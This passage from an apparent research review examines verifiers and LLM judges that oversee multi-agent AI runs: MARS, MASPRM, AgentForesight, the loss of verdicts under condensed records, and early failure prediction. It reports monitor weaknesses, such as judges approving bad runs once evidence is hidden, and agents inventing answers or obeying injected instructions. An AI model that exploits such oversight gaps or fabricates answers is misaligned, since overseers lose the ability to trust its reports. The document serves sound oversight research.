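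Systems that work in rounds also blur the distinction. *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes Debate and DyLAN as systems in which all agents respond in parallel in every round, and the final answer typically comes from combining the last round's answers. After the first round of Debate, the record therefore already contains two proposed answers, so judging the unfinished run is much closer to grading completed answers than to judging the solar run before the writer has started.

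A longer test of MAS-Zero also suggests that unfinished work was not the main obstacle. It ran five iterations instead of one, so most checkpoints came before the end, and the test was closer to judging intermediate work than some of the main results are. Verification raised accuracy in eight of nine comparisons (three verifiers on three sets of questions), compared with four of nine in the single-iteration version. The judge raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME questions from 44.5 to 58.3 percent, and the outcome reward model raised it on GAIA from 11.9 to 29.5 percent. The only loss was a third of a point, for the process reward model on GAIA. However, the test covered one system and few questions, and the extra iterations may have given the verifiers better candidates to choose from.

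### A rubric written for unfinished work

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, wrote a judge's prompt specifically for partial runs. Their method, MARS, starts from a failed run and searches for a way to repair it:

1. Choose a saved state of the system from those explored so far.
2. Have a model check the judge's last diagnosis against the record, then roll back to an earlier step, continue with advice about the error, or continue unchanged.
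3. Unless the choice was to roll back, run the agents for four more steps.
4. Have the judge diagnose the resulting run and score it from 0 to 1.
5. Add the score to the totals for that state and the states that led to it.

The search repeats these steps up to 75 times and stops early if a run scores 1. The rubric has five levels.

| Score | State of the run |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete, with retrieved evidence for the answer and the same answer when the judge derives it independently |
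| 0.8–0.9 | Substantial progress and no detected failure |
| 0.5–0.7 | Useful progress, but important steps remain or progress has stalled |
| 0.2–0.4 | Little progress, or a clear but recoverable error |
| 0.0–0.1 | Severe errors, repeated loops, work on the wrong task or an invented final answer |

The prompt tells the judge not to penalise a run for being short, and a missing final answer does not by itself count as failure. It also includes MAST's 14 failure types as a checklist. If the run contains an answer, the judge must quote the tool output behind it and derive the answer again from the quotation alone. Unsupported answers and statements that the information is unavailable can score at most 0.3. On the catalogue question, the two invented answers would therefore lose their advantage over the honest failure, which has the same cap. The solar run at step four would belong in the 0.2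 to 0.4 band, provided the judge noticed that the table gives the wrong quantity.

These scores describe progress and do not estimate the prefix value. MARS can tolerate that because it uses them only to decide where to search next. When a state already has the maximum of three continuations, the search picks the continuation c with the highest value of

Q(c)/N(c) + 1.41 √(ln N(p)/N(c)).

Q(c) is the total of the scores at and below c, N(c) is the number of visits to c, and N(p) is the number of visits to the state before it. After eight visits to that earlier state, a continuation that averaged 0.6 over four visits gets 0.6 + 1.02 = 1.62, while one that scored 0.3 on its only visit gets 0.3 + 2.03 = 2.33, so the search tries the lower-scoring one next. An undeserved low score delays a good continuation but need not eliminate it, whereas the greedy selection that Venkataramani and colleagues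 used permanently discards the lower-ranked candidates.

Lu and Zhang tested MARS on 1,310 failed runs by teams of five agents, covering four models and four ways of organising the team. On the 165 GAIA tasks, a team of GPT-5.4-mini agents with a central manager first solved 35.8 percent, then 60.0 percent after MARS repaired 40 of its 106 failed runs. The next best method reached 52.1 percent, and *DoVer*, an earlier method that edits the manager's plans and messages, reached 51.5 percent. MARS had the highest success rate with every model and every way of organising the team.

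The results show that a search guided by scores on partial runs can work, but they don't show how accurate the scores are. No experiment tested the method without the rubric. Removing the failure checklist reduced the number of solved tasks from 20 to 17 out of 66, while three repeats of the full method on the same tasks solved between 18 and 20. Lu and Zhang say that their judge sometimes misinterprets a partial run, which is why another model checks the diagnosis before acting on it. The method was applied only to runs that had already failed according to the benchmark's answer key, so it could not spoil a run that was going well, whereas an overseer of live runs could.

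A smaller experiment varied how often the judge scored the run. On the same 66 tasks, MARS solved 15 with scoring every two steps, 20 with every four, 21 with every six and 18 with every eight. When each repair ran to the end before being scored, MARS solved 15 and used 3.6 times as many tokens as with scoring every four steps. Short intervals may give the agents too little time to make progress, and long ones let errors spread. The differences between four, six and eight steps are small enough to be noise.

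### When the record reaches the verifier in condensed form

Verifiers often receive an incomplete record, even when nobody has chosen to shorten it. Software may log a series of operations as one action, a subagent may return only its result, or an agent may compress its history to save space. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how this affects verdicts. They took about 2,200 items from four benchmarks of agent runs and had seven models judge each one, first with the full record and then with part of it hidden, while keeping the run, the question and the correct verdict the same.

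When a marker for a single action replaced several tool calls, 31.0 percent of the verdicts that were correct with the full record became wrong or disappeared. The share was 30.9 percent when a marker for delegated work hid part of the run, and 20.3 percent when a marker replaced the earlier history. Putting the hidden part back restored 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts, but 5.2 percent of the verdicts that had stayed correct were then lost.

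The kind of failure depended on how the judge worked. The first two columns of figures below give the share of correct verdicts lost when delegation hid part of the run. The last column gives the share of runs that a judge rightly rejected with the full record but approved when part was missing, and covers all three kinds of hiding on two benchmarks with clear approvals and rejections.

| How the judge works | Verdict becomes wrong | Verdict disappears | Rightly rejected run gets approval |
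|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict directly | 16.5% | 0.8% | 41.3% |
| First decides whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.4% | 23.6% | 29.4% |
| Can request the hidden part | 16.5% | 7.0% | 26.2% |
| Decides on sufficiency, then audits its own verdict | 9.2% | 41.0% | 24.8% |

The direct judge lost the fewest verdicts overall, but it has the most dangerous weakness for an overseer, because it tends to approve bad runs once the evidence against them is no longer visible. It made the opposite error, rejecting a good run that it had approved before, in only 6.6 percent of cases. When a judge answers "insufficient evidence", the overseer at least knows to fetch more of the record. The extra audit was not worthwhile, since it corrected 8.7 percent of wrong or missing verdicts and ruined 28.5 percent of correct ones.

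The experiment provides only limited evidence about multi-agent runs in progress. The runs were complete, and no second agent took part in the delegation test, in which Sheshanarayana and Goli hid part of an existing run behind a marker. They also replaced earlier history with a marker instead of a written summary, so the 20.3 percent does not estimate what a good summary would lose.

Some of the losses also reflect unstable judges more than missing evidence. In a smaller test with two of the models, repeating the question with the same shortened record recovered 22 to 33 percent of lost verdicts. Restoring the names and order of the hidden tool calls recovered 34 to 54 percent, and restoring everything recovered 74 to 83 percent. This steady improvement still supports the main finding that the content of the record matters.

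The judges were often unreliable even when they had the full record of a completed run. On ATBench, a set of runs with safety labels, the direct judge based on Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) had a balanced accuracy of 56.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same judge reached 76.5 percent on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

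*MAS-Loop* (2026) provides related evidence from multi-agent systems. Its small reward model did worse than the best LLM judges when given only a system's design (the agents' roles, tools and connections). When also given a record of how the system had carried out the task, it matched a DeepSeek judge with the same access on one benchmark and narrowly beat it on another. Judging with the record took about four times as many tokens.

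### Choices a practitioner can defend

An LLM judge is the best starting point, preferably one trained for evaluation, although the evidence that this training helps is thin. A process reward model for mathematics is hard to justify for any other work, and on multi-agent mathematics it needs testing before anyone relies on it. The simplest test is to replace the verifier with a random choice among the same candidates. If accuracy stays the same, the verifier isn't helping. The other comparison to make is with a majority vote over several complete runs of the plain system, using the same total budget.

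Checks are easiest to justify at handovers, when one agent is about to build on another's work. In the solar run, that means checking the capacity table before the writer uses it. This recommendation is inferred from how errors spread, because no study reviewed here compared handovers with other checkpoints. When one agent works for a long stretch, checking every four to six steps is a reasonable starting point, to be adjusted after testing on the system being checked.

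The judge should receive the task, the current step and the original text of whatever that step relies on. For the capacity table, that includes the web page with its headings and dates. The full history can stay in storage, as long as the judge or a person can retrieve exact passages from it. Summaries may be acceptable for self-contained reasoning, but replacing retrieved evidence with a summary is risky.

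The prompt should state that the run is unfinished and explain which agents will act next. Each question should cover one thing, such as whether the table answers the planner's request. The prompt should also require a quotation for every factual claim and allow "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Someone then has to compare a sample of the verdicts with labels for the same question. Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a disappointing result came from bad verdicts, similar candidates or later agents undoing a good choice.

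None of these results establishes a score at which an overseer should interrupt a run. Venkataramani and colleagues used verifiers only to rank candidates, and Lu and Zhang used verifiers to direct a search through runs that had already failed.

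## Training a verifier on multi-agent runs

Venkataramani and colleagues blamed the weak results of existing reward models on training data that contained no multi-agent runs. Three projects have trained verifiers on such runs, and each verifier did well on teams and tasks close to its training data. But none of the projects trained the same verifier on single-model solutions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from multi-agent data.

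### How MASPRM gets its labels

Yazdani and colleagues built MASPRM (Multi-Agent System Process Reward Model) for fixed teams of agents whose final answers a program can check. On mathematics problems, for example, a reader restates the question, a planner proposes a method, a solver carries it out, and a verifying agent gives the final answer. Each agent sees only the messages it sent or received, while MASPRM takes as input every message so far, in order, and the identity of the next agent to act.

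The labels come from a tree search, which explores many versions of the same run. For each training problem, the search repeats these steps 40 times:

1. Start from the question and follow messages already in the tree. At each point, choose the message with the best combination of past results and a bonus for having had few tries.
2. On reaching a point that the search has not yet explored, sample up to three possible messages from the agent whose turn it is.
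3. Continue in the same way to a final answer, and compare it with the answer key.
4. Score the run +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and add that score to the total of every message on the path.

The value of a message is its total divided by the number of runs that passed through it. In an invented example, the planner has proposed three plans for one problem. Plan A led to the right answer in 6 of 8 runs, plan B in 2 of 5 and plan C in 1 of 4. Their values are (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2 and (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. A value v corresponds to a success rate of (1 + v)/2, so it is close to a prefix value, except that the search partly chose the later messages, favouring those that had worked before.

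These values are rough, especially late in a run. If 40 runs are split evenly among three choices at each turn, each possible first message gets about 13 runs, each second message about 4, and each third message only one or two. If two messages at the third turn each have a 50 percent chance of success and are tried once, their results will differ half the time, and the training data will then rank one above the other by luck. Much of this noise should average out over the tens of thousands of comparisons in the training data.

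MASPRM learns from pairs of alternative messages that the same agent could have sent at the same point. If s⁺ is the state after the better message and s⁻ the state after the worse one, the loss is

−log [ exp V(s⁺) / (exp V(s⁺) + exp V(s⁻)) ],

where V is the model's score, between −1 and 1. If the model gives plan A 0.3 and plan C 0.1, the fraction in brackets is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. Widening the gap between the scores to 1 lowers the loss to 0.31.

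Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the scores only rank alternatives. An overseer with a single run therefore can't set a threshold on them.

Yazdani and colleagues also trained a model that predicts the values themselves, which would suit an overseer better. When used to guide search, its 7-billion-parameter version did 9.6 points worse than the pairwise model on grade-school mathematics, but only 0.3 to 1.2 points worse on three other question sets. They do not report how accurate either model's scores are on individual prefixes, so anyone using the scores as forecasts has to measure that first.

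### What the scores add to a search

There is no answer key at test time, so MASPRM's scores guide the search. In beam search, the next agent proposes five messages, MASPRM scores the state after each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one or three before the next agent acts. Tree search works much as it does in training, but it runs 10 rounds instead of 40 and uses MASPRM's score in place of the checked answer.

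The agents ran on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and LogiQA (logical reasoning about short texts). The table gives accuracy in percent. In the beam-search rows, the search keeps one candidate at a time. The labels 1.5B and 7B are the scorers' parameter counts in billions.

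| Method | Agent calls per GSM8K question | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 4 | 47.2 | 31.0 | 48.4 | 32.5 |
| Majority vote over five runs | 20 | 63.4 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 35.4 |
| Beam search, MASPRM 1.5B | 20 | 63.4 | 42.5 | 58.7 | 36.1 |
| Beam search, MASPRM 7B | 20 | 73.4 | 50.4 | 72.4 | 44.1 |
| Tree search, no trained scorer | 38.2 | 62.5 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 36.5 |
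| Tree search, outcome reward model 7B | 34.5 | 68.4 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| Tree search, MASPRM 1.5B | 34.7 | 69.8 | 47.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| Tree search, MASPRM 7B | 34.4 | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

The search without a trained scorer used the probability that the acting agent assigned to its own message. The outcome reward model was trained on the same runs as MASPRM but scored only finished runs. With tree search, the small MASPRM beat even the large outcome model on all four sets. At equal size, MASPRM led by 2.0 to 3.0 points with the small models and by 4.1 to 14.5 points with the large ones. This is good evidence that scoring unfinished work helps a search choose among partial runs. MASPRM's advantage was smaller when the scorers only weighted the votes of five finished runs. In that setting, the small outcome model matched or slightly beat the small MASPRM.

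The beam search in the table uses the same number of agent calls as a majority vote over five runs. It did no better than the vote on either mathematics set with the small scorer, but gained 10.0 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on MATH with the large one. Much of the benefit therefore came from using a scorer nearly five times the size of the agents. No experiment tests how well that larger model answers the questions on its own.

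MASPRM's success with such small agents does not show that a trained verifier of this size could steer much stronger ones, such as the GPT-5-mini agents Venkataramani and colleagues used.

In one test, MASPRM received only the messages that the acting agent could see, and accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.5 points. The rest of the record evidently helps in judging an agent's message, even in these small teams.

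Scoring takes far less time than generating the work. On GSM8K, one scorer call took 0.16 seconds, one agent call took about 19 seconds, and a tree search took about 11 minutes per question on Nvidia V100 GPUs. Making the labels takes far more computation than scoring. For GSM8K's 7,100 training problems, the search needed up to 3.4 million agent calls, and training the larger scorer then took up to 72 hours on the team's eight GPUs.

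### Examples of runs going wrong

Zhang and colleagues trained AgentForesight-7B, which is much closer to what an overseer needs. After every turn, it reads the record so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies a step and an agent. AFTraj-2K, the dataset used to train and test it, contains 2,272 runs (1,158 successful and 1,114 failed) on coding, mathematics and research questions. Most of the teams are pairs, such as a code writer with a tester or a manager with a search agent, and the average run lasts 11.5 turns.

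A successful run may contain an error that another agent repaired or that the final check missed. Labeling every prefix of such a run "safe" would teach the verifier to ignore errors. The researchers therefore kept a successful run only if its answer strictly matched the reference, no tool call had failed, and a GPT-5.4 judge found each turn consistent with its stated sub-goal. "Safe" here means free of errors that would change the outcome, so a prefix with this label may still include harmful actions or an agent breaking its rules.

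All 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 mathematics failures contain errors that the researchers inserted into successful runs. In one, a tester runs the code and every test passes. In the inserted turn, the tester then reports an off-by-one error that does not exist and rejects the solution. This mistake is easy to see because it contradicts the test result immediately before it.

Of the 470 failures on research questions, 322 occurred naturally and needed a label for the decisive error. Five calls to GPT-5.4 proposed candidate steps, and three more checked whether each step contained a substantial error, whether it caused the failure and whether any earlier step was to blame. A label was accepted only if at least two of the three checks approved it on every point. This vote is less strict than it looks because every call used the same model and could make the same mistakes.

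Each failed training run provides two prefixes that differ by one turn. Suppose the solar run failed and its label gives the searcher's capacity table as the cause. The correct verdict would be to continue for the prefix that stops just before the table, and an alarm naming the searcher and that step for the prefix that includes it. Since the task and earlier turns are the same, the model has to use the new turn to tell the two apart.

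### Why the training has two stages

The first stage uses only these pairs. For a prefix x with correct verdict v* and wrong verdict v, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(v*|x)/π₀(v*|x) − log π(v|x)/π₀(v|x) ] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original Qwen2.5-7B model, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the correct verdict relative to the wrong one, compared with the original model.

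The second stage is reinforcement learning on whole verdicts. Letting a safe prefix continue earns +1, and a missed error or a false alarm costs 1. A justified alarm earns a weighted sum of a score for the agent and a score for the step, which is

exp( −(k̂ − k*)² / 2σₛ² ),

where k̂ is the step that the verifier names, k* is the labelled step and σₛ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The model gives eight answers to each prefix, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

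Zhang and colleagues say that when they tried single-stage reinforcement learning, the model ended up answering "safe" on every prefix. They attribute this to a reward too sparse to teach the model both to tell safe prefixes from unsafe ones and to locate the error. The training method makes such a collapse hard to escape, because if all eight answers to a faulty prefix are "safe", they get the same reward and none is reinforced over the others.

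However, the paper's ablation does not show a complete collapse. The untrained model scored 21.1 on Exact-F1 (explained below), the first stage alone 35.6, the second stage alone 50.4, and both together 66.4. A verifier that never raised an alarm would have scored zero. Either the collapse occurred in a different attempt, or the paper overstates it. The ablation does support using both stages, most clearly on research questions, where the second stage alone scored 19.0 and the full method 48.7.

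### Alarms on held-out runs

The test used 332 runs that were not in the model's training data, 169 successful and 163 failed. Each verifier checked a run turn by turn and stopped at its first alarm. Exact-F1 combines recall, the share of failed runs in which the verifier identified the labelled step, with precision, the share of alarms that identified it. The paper's formula counts only alarms on failed runs, but the published scores make sense only if alarms on successful runs count too.

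| Verifier | Exact-F1 | Average distance from labelled step | Failed runs with the exact step named | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 66.4 | 0.59 | 59.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.6 | 1.77 | 54.0% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.7 | 1.94 | 47.2% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7 | 2.19 | 38.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 2.67 | 38.0% | 85.8% |
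| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5 | 2.85 | 33.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 21.1 | 2.75 | 36.2% | 46.2% |

AgentForesight-7B named the labelled step in 97 of the 163 failed runs, named a different step in 28 and raised no alarm in 38. It raised 4 false alarms on the 169 successful runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best prompted model, named the labelled step in 88 failed runs but raised 73 false alarms on the successful ones. Compared with that model, the main benefit of training was fewer false alarms.

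That benefit may be smaller in practice, because the filters had removed the successful runs most likely to cause false alarms. Three of the four false alarms came from mathematics runs in which a verifying agent corrected itself. In one, the agent's tools marked the correct answer, 11, as wrong, and AgentForesight-7B raised its alarm before the agent reworked the problem and confirmed 11. Pitre and colleagues found errors in about nine in ten successful debates, so recovery is probably common in ordinary runs too, and the false-alarm rate for those runs is likely to be higher than 2.4 percent.

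The distance in the table measures how accurately an alarm identifies the faulty step, not how early the alarm comes. An alarm on the last turn that correctly identifies step 3 gets a perfect score, although an overseer would have wanted it much sooner.

The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, which labelled the natural failures, and other more capable models of its generation. AgentForesight-7B is still faster, at about one second per check on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 26 seconds through its provider and cost about three dollars per thousand checks.

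### Judging designs and finished runs

*MAS-Loop* trains a verifier, MAS-JudgeRM, to choose among whole multi-agent systems. One model designs a system, which attempts a task. A second model reads the record of that run and proposes a limited repair, such as a new agent or a different connection. The repaired system attempts the same task, and the scores of the two runs show which system did better.

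Because a single run can succeed by luck, *MAS-Loop* adds up each side's scores over several pairs of runs for the same task. It keeps the task only if the totals differ by at least 2 points and at least 25 percent, and then drops individual pairs that favor the side with the lower total. This left 8,223 pairs of systems and 2,063 of the 10,000 tasks, which came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. MAS-JudgeRM learns from these pairs with the same kind of pairwise loss as MASPRM.

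In the test, one of 16 candidate systems was chosen for each task, and its answer was scored. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for deep-research agents, was not used in training. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| How the system was chosen | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 53.0 | 7.7 |
| Majority vote over the answers | 55.5 | 11.9 |
| MAS-JudgeRM, design only | 57.5 | 11.3 |
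| Best LLM judge, design only | 58.0 | 15.5 |
| MAS-JudgeRM, design and execution | 60.0 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge, design and execution | 60.0 | 20.8 |
| Perfect choice among the 16 | 77.0 | 26.8 |

Given only the design, MAS-JudgeRM scored slightly below a majority vote on BrowseComp-Plus, and access to the execution record doubled its accuracy there. Its lead over the DeepSeek judge is not meaningful, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 168 questions, which would make the gap only three questions.

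Reading the execution records raised the number of tokens that MAS-JudgeRM processed from 2.3 to 8.9 million on HotpotQA and from 3.2 to 12.8 million on BrowseComp-Plus. The full difference in compute is larger than this roughly fourfold increase, because all 16 systems have to run before a verifier can compare their records, while a verifier that reads only designs can choose one system before any of them runs.

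An overseer can use the design-only score as a forecast before a run starts, but gets the other score only after the run ends. The main experiments don't test MAS-JudgeRM on runs that have started but not finished, so it offers little help with the solar run at step four.

### Do the labels show where success was lost?

Shen and colleagues found that LLM judges rarely picked the step at which a coding agent's chance of success fell most. A verifier trained on judges' labels could therefore miss that step, even if it learns to identify where mistakes become visible to a reader.

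The objection applies most directly to AgentForesight's natural failures. It applies less to its inserted errors because the researchers knew which step they had changed, although one failed continuation does not prove that the change was decisive. It does not apply to MASPRM or MAS-JudgeRM, whose labels come from the outcomes of actual runs.

Exact-F1 can't test the objection, because the test labels come from the same procedures as the training labels, and a high score shows only that the model reproduces them. The model scored 77.4 on mathematics and 78.9 on coding, where most errors were inserted, but 48.7 on research questions, where most labels came from judges. The lower score could be due to faulty labels from the judges, or research questions may just be harder to check.

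One disputed case shows how arbitrary a label can be. A manager agent had to determine whether both Cypress and Ajuga are genera. It answered "Yes" without looking anything up, repeated this on the next turn, and then submitted it, although the reference answer was "no". The AFTraj-2K label puts the decisive error at the repetition. AgentForesight-7B flagged the first "Yes" and was therefore marked wrong, though an overseer would probably prefer its prediction.

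Whether a run failed does not depend on which step the judges chose. AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm on 125 of 163 failed runs and only 4 of 169 successful ones, so it must have learned something that separates the two groups. The researchers built the dataset with conspicuous inserted errors in the failed runs and carefully cleaned successful runs, which may explain part of that separation. A more convincing test would restart the team many times just before and just after each step the verifier blames, and would include successful runs in which agents made and repaired mistakes.

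A model can also learn to check steps without being given step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about a finished solution, label each step and predict whether the whole solution was correct. They rewarded only the prediction about the whole solution. Training on 3,200 mathematics solutions with known outcomes raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on a test of finding the first wrong step. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without extra training.

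On single-agent runs, the same method raised the model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. Fan and colleagues expect the method to help less when the outcome does not depend largely on whether the steps are correct. A team with a reviewer who repairs mistakes seems to be such a case. The tests also measure whether the model finds wrong steps, so they do not show whether it could tell when a run became less likely to succeed.

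### Transfer to new agents, tasks and arrangements

MASPRM has the most thorough transfer tests. Yazdani and colleagues trained the larger scorer on one set of questions and used it, without further training, to guide tree search on another. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training set → test set | No trained scorer | Transferred scorer | Scorer trained on the test set's own subject matter |
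|---|---|---|---|
| MATH → GSM8K | 62.5 | 73.6 | 82.9 |
| GSM8K → MATH | 42.5 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| LogiQA → MMLU | 60.5 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| MMLU → LogiQA | 36.5 | 41.8 | 45.5 |

In each case, the transferred scorer kept between 54 and 59 percent of the gain. The two mathematics sets use the same team of four agents. MMLU uses two debaters and a judge, while LogiQA uses one agent to list constraints, one to work out what they imply and one to check the options. Transfer between MMLU and LogiQA therefore apparently also involved a change of team. No test transferred a scorer between mathematics and general knowledge.

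Most of the benefit remained when the Qwen agents were replaced with agents based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Neither MASPRM nor the outcome model was retrained, and MASPRM beat the outcome model by 4.0 to 8.0 points and search without a trained scorer by 8.7 to 13.0. On GSM8K, however, the Llama team reached only 75.3 percent with MASPRM's guidance, compared with 82.9 percent for the Qwen team, although the Llama team did better in a single run without guidance. MASPRM may have learned some patterns specific to the agents whose runs it was trained on.

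Two new arrangements of Qwen agents reached 81.4 and 80.9 percent on GSM8K using a MASPRM scorer trained on the original team. This is encouraging, but Yazdani and colleagues did not run the same search on the new teams without the scorer, so the search itself may account for much of the gain. They also tried a team that adds a round of revision when its judge finds disagreement. It reached 84.6 percent, but they trained a new scorer for it, so this result tests the method and not whether a scorer transfers to a new team.

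Zhang and colleagues tested AgentForesight-7B on Who&When, whose failed runs come from other multi-agent systems. They report that it named the right step 57.7 percent of the time and the right agent 73.1 percent, compared with 38.1 and 66.7 percent for GPT-4.1. The step it named was on average 1.62 steps from the labelled one, compared with 2.35 for the next best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They give no result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest competitor in the main test.

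These percentages do not fit the same number of runs. AgentForesight's match 15 and 19 out of 26, while GPT-4.1's match 16 and 28 out of 42, which suggests that each model was scored only on the runs where it raised an alarm. If so, AgentForesight-7B found about as many labelled steps as GPT-4.1 but raised fewer alarms. Who&When contains no successful runs, so the test cannot show whether AgentForesight-7B also raises fewer false alarms. The 20-point lead is therefore much weaker evidence of transfer than it appears.

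MAS-JudgeRM was trained only on HotpotQA, but it transferred well to BrowseComp-Plus when judging finished runs. It is also the only one of these verifiers with a substantial test on adaptive designs, since its candidate systems differ from task to task. The tests on unfinished runs cover only agents that take turns, so someone overseeing several searchers working in parallel would have to collect new runs and test the verifier again.

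## Predicting failure early and limiting false alarms

AgentForesight-7B gives early warnings for teams of agents, but nearly all other research on early warning concerns agents that work alone. Two of these single-agent studies seem to conflict. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's confidence halfway through a web-research task poorly predicts whether it will succeed. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that failure was often predictable after an agent's first action. An overseer needs to know which result is more likely to apply to a long run by several agents, and how many good runs a warning system would interrupt.

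### How to measure a warning

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor that puts every run's risk between 0.90 and 0.91 can still have an AUROC of 1.

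Calibration is how closely predicted chances of success match actual success rates. Of the runs given a 70 percent chance of success, about 70 percent should succeed. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean score and the actual success rate across groups of predictions with similar scores, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated predictor can still be useless for picking out bad runs, for example if it gives every run the overall success rate.

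Neither measure shows whether warnings come in time or how many successful runs trigger them. Lead time is the interval between the first alarm and the end of a failed run, and the false-alarm rate per run is the share of successful runs that get at least one alarm. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why an overseer needs both. On three of its four benchmarks, a simple anomaly detector raised an alarm in every failed run and in no more than 10 percent of successful ones. But on average only 4 to 8 percent of the run remained when the alarm came, which is about one step in a run of 15.

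### Results from single agents

Li and colleagues asked the agent for a confidence score at every step and also measured the probability the model had assigned to its own words. Ruan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads the agent's hidden activations (the numbers a language model computes internally) at the end of each action. PrefixGuard is a small neural network that reads the text of each step. The model in *Divergent Paths* compares an unfinished run with labelled runs of the same task.

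| Study | Agents and task | Signal | Point in the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five models, web research and expert questions | Stated confidence | Halfway | AUROC 0.60 |
| Li and colleagues | The same | Stated confidence | End | AUROC 0.85 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, crafting game | Hidden activations | First round | AUROC 0.86 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, simulated web shop | Hidden activations | First round | AUROC 0.59 |
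| Ruan and colleagues | The same | Hidden activations | Third round | AUROC 0.90 |
| Huang and colleagues | Four agents, customer service | Text of the steps | Any step before the last | Alarms on 88% of failures and 11% of successes |
| *Divergent Paths* | Three models, customer service | Comparison with labelled runs | When the model is 90% confident | Predicts 45% of runs early, and 84% of these predictions are right |

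None of these studies was designed to test teams of agents. Results also vary a lot within a single study. Halfway through the run, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 across the five models, and the probe was close to chance in the first two rounds when Llama-3.2-3B used the web shop.

### Does the signal explain the difference?

Hidden activations seem to contain information that simple measures of behaviour miss. Ruan and colleagues replaced the activations in their method with token probabilities, text lengths and a count of error messages, and changed nothing else. In the web shop, with a target of keeping 95 percent of successful runs, stopping runs early saved 41.6 percent of the tokens when the method used activations and 9.9 percent when it used behaviour alone, the widest gap among their six settings. They did not compare the probe with a capable model reading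 the record.

Li and colleagues tried such a reader on the runs of one model, GLM-4.7. The reader, GLM-5.1, looked for repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the reader. The middle of these runs therefore contained useful evidence that the agent's confidence did not reflect.

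The wording of the question is part of the reason. In the main experiments, the agent had to rate how likely its next action was to find relevant information. Halfway through a run, the average rating was 77 percent, while 31 percent of the runs succeeded. Li and colleagues call this overconfidence, but an agent can expect a useful search result and still be unlikely to answer the whole question. With two other prompts, the agent had to judge whether continuing along its current path would lead to the right answer, and one model tested with them showed the same weak early results. Even that judgment isn't a forecast of the run, because the agent may abandon its current path.

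On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly changed direction in 87 percent of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. In one example, the agent had to name a school headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches, even though the fourth combined the clues correctly. At the next step it opened the right man's page, and its confidence rose to 85 percent.

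Confidence became more informative after the last change of direction, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that these changes weaken early predictions. But the steps after the last change are closer to the end, when predictions are easier anyway. Results from TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line and earlier actions are harder to undo, provide better support. Only half of those runs included a change of direction, and the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. These tasks differ from web research in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

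### A predictor may only recognise hard tasks

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 percent success rate. A predictor identifies whether a task is easy or hard but ignores what the agent does. Hard tasks account for 90 percent of failed runs, and easy tasks account for 90 percent of successful runs. If we pick one failed run and one successful run at random, the predictor gives the failed run the higher risk with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and gives both the same risk with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Among runs of the same task, the AUROC is 0.5 because the predictor gives them all the same risk.

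That is higher than the 0.86 that Ruan and colleagues report for the first round. They never split runs of the same task between training and testing, so the probe could not have memorised which tasks fail. It could still have learned that recipes with many ingredients tend to fail, because the hidden state after the first action reflects the whole task description. They give no AUROC for runs of the same task, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.86 comes from task difficulty. The rise from 0.59 to 0.90 in the web shop is better evidence that the probe also responds to events in the run, since the task description was equally available in the first and third rounds.

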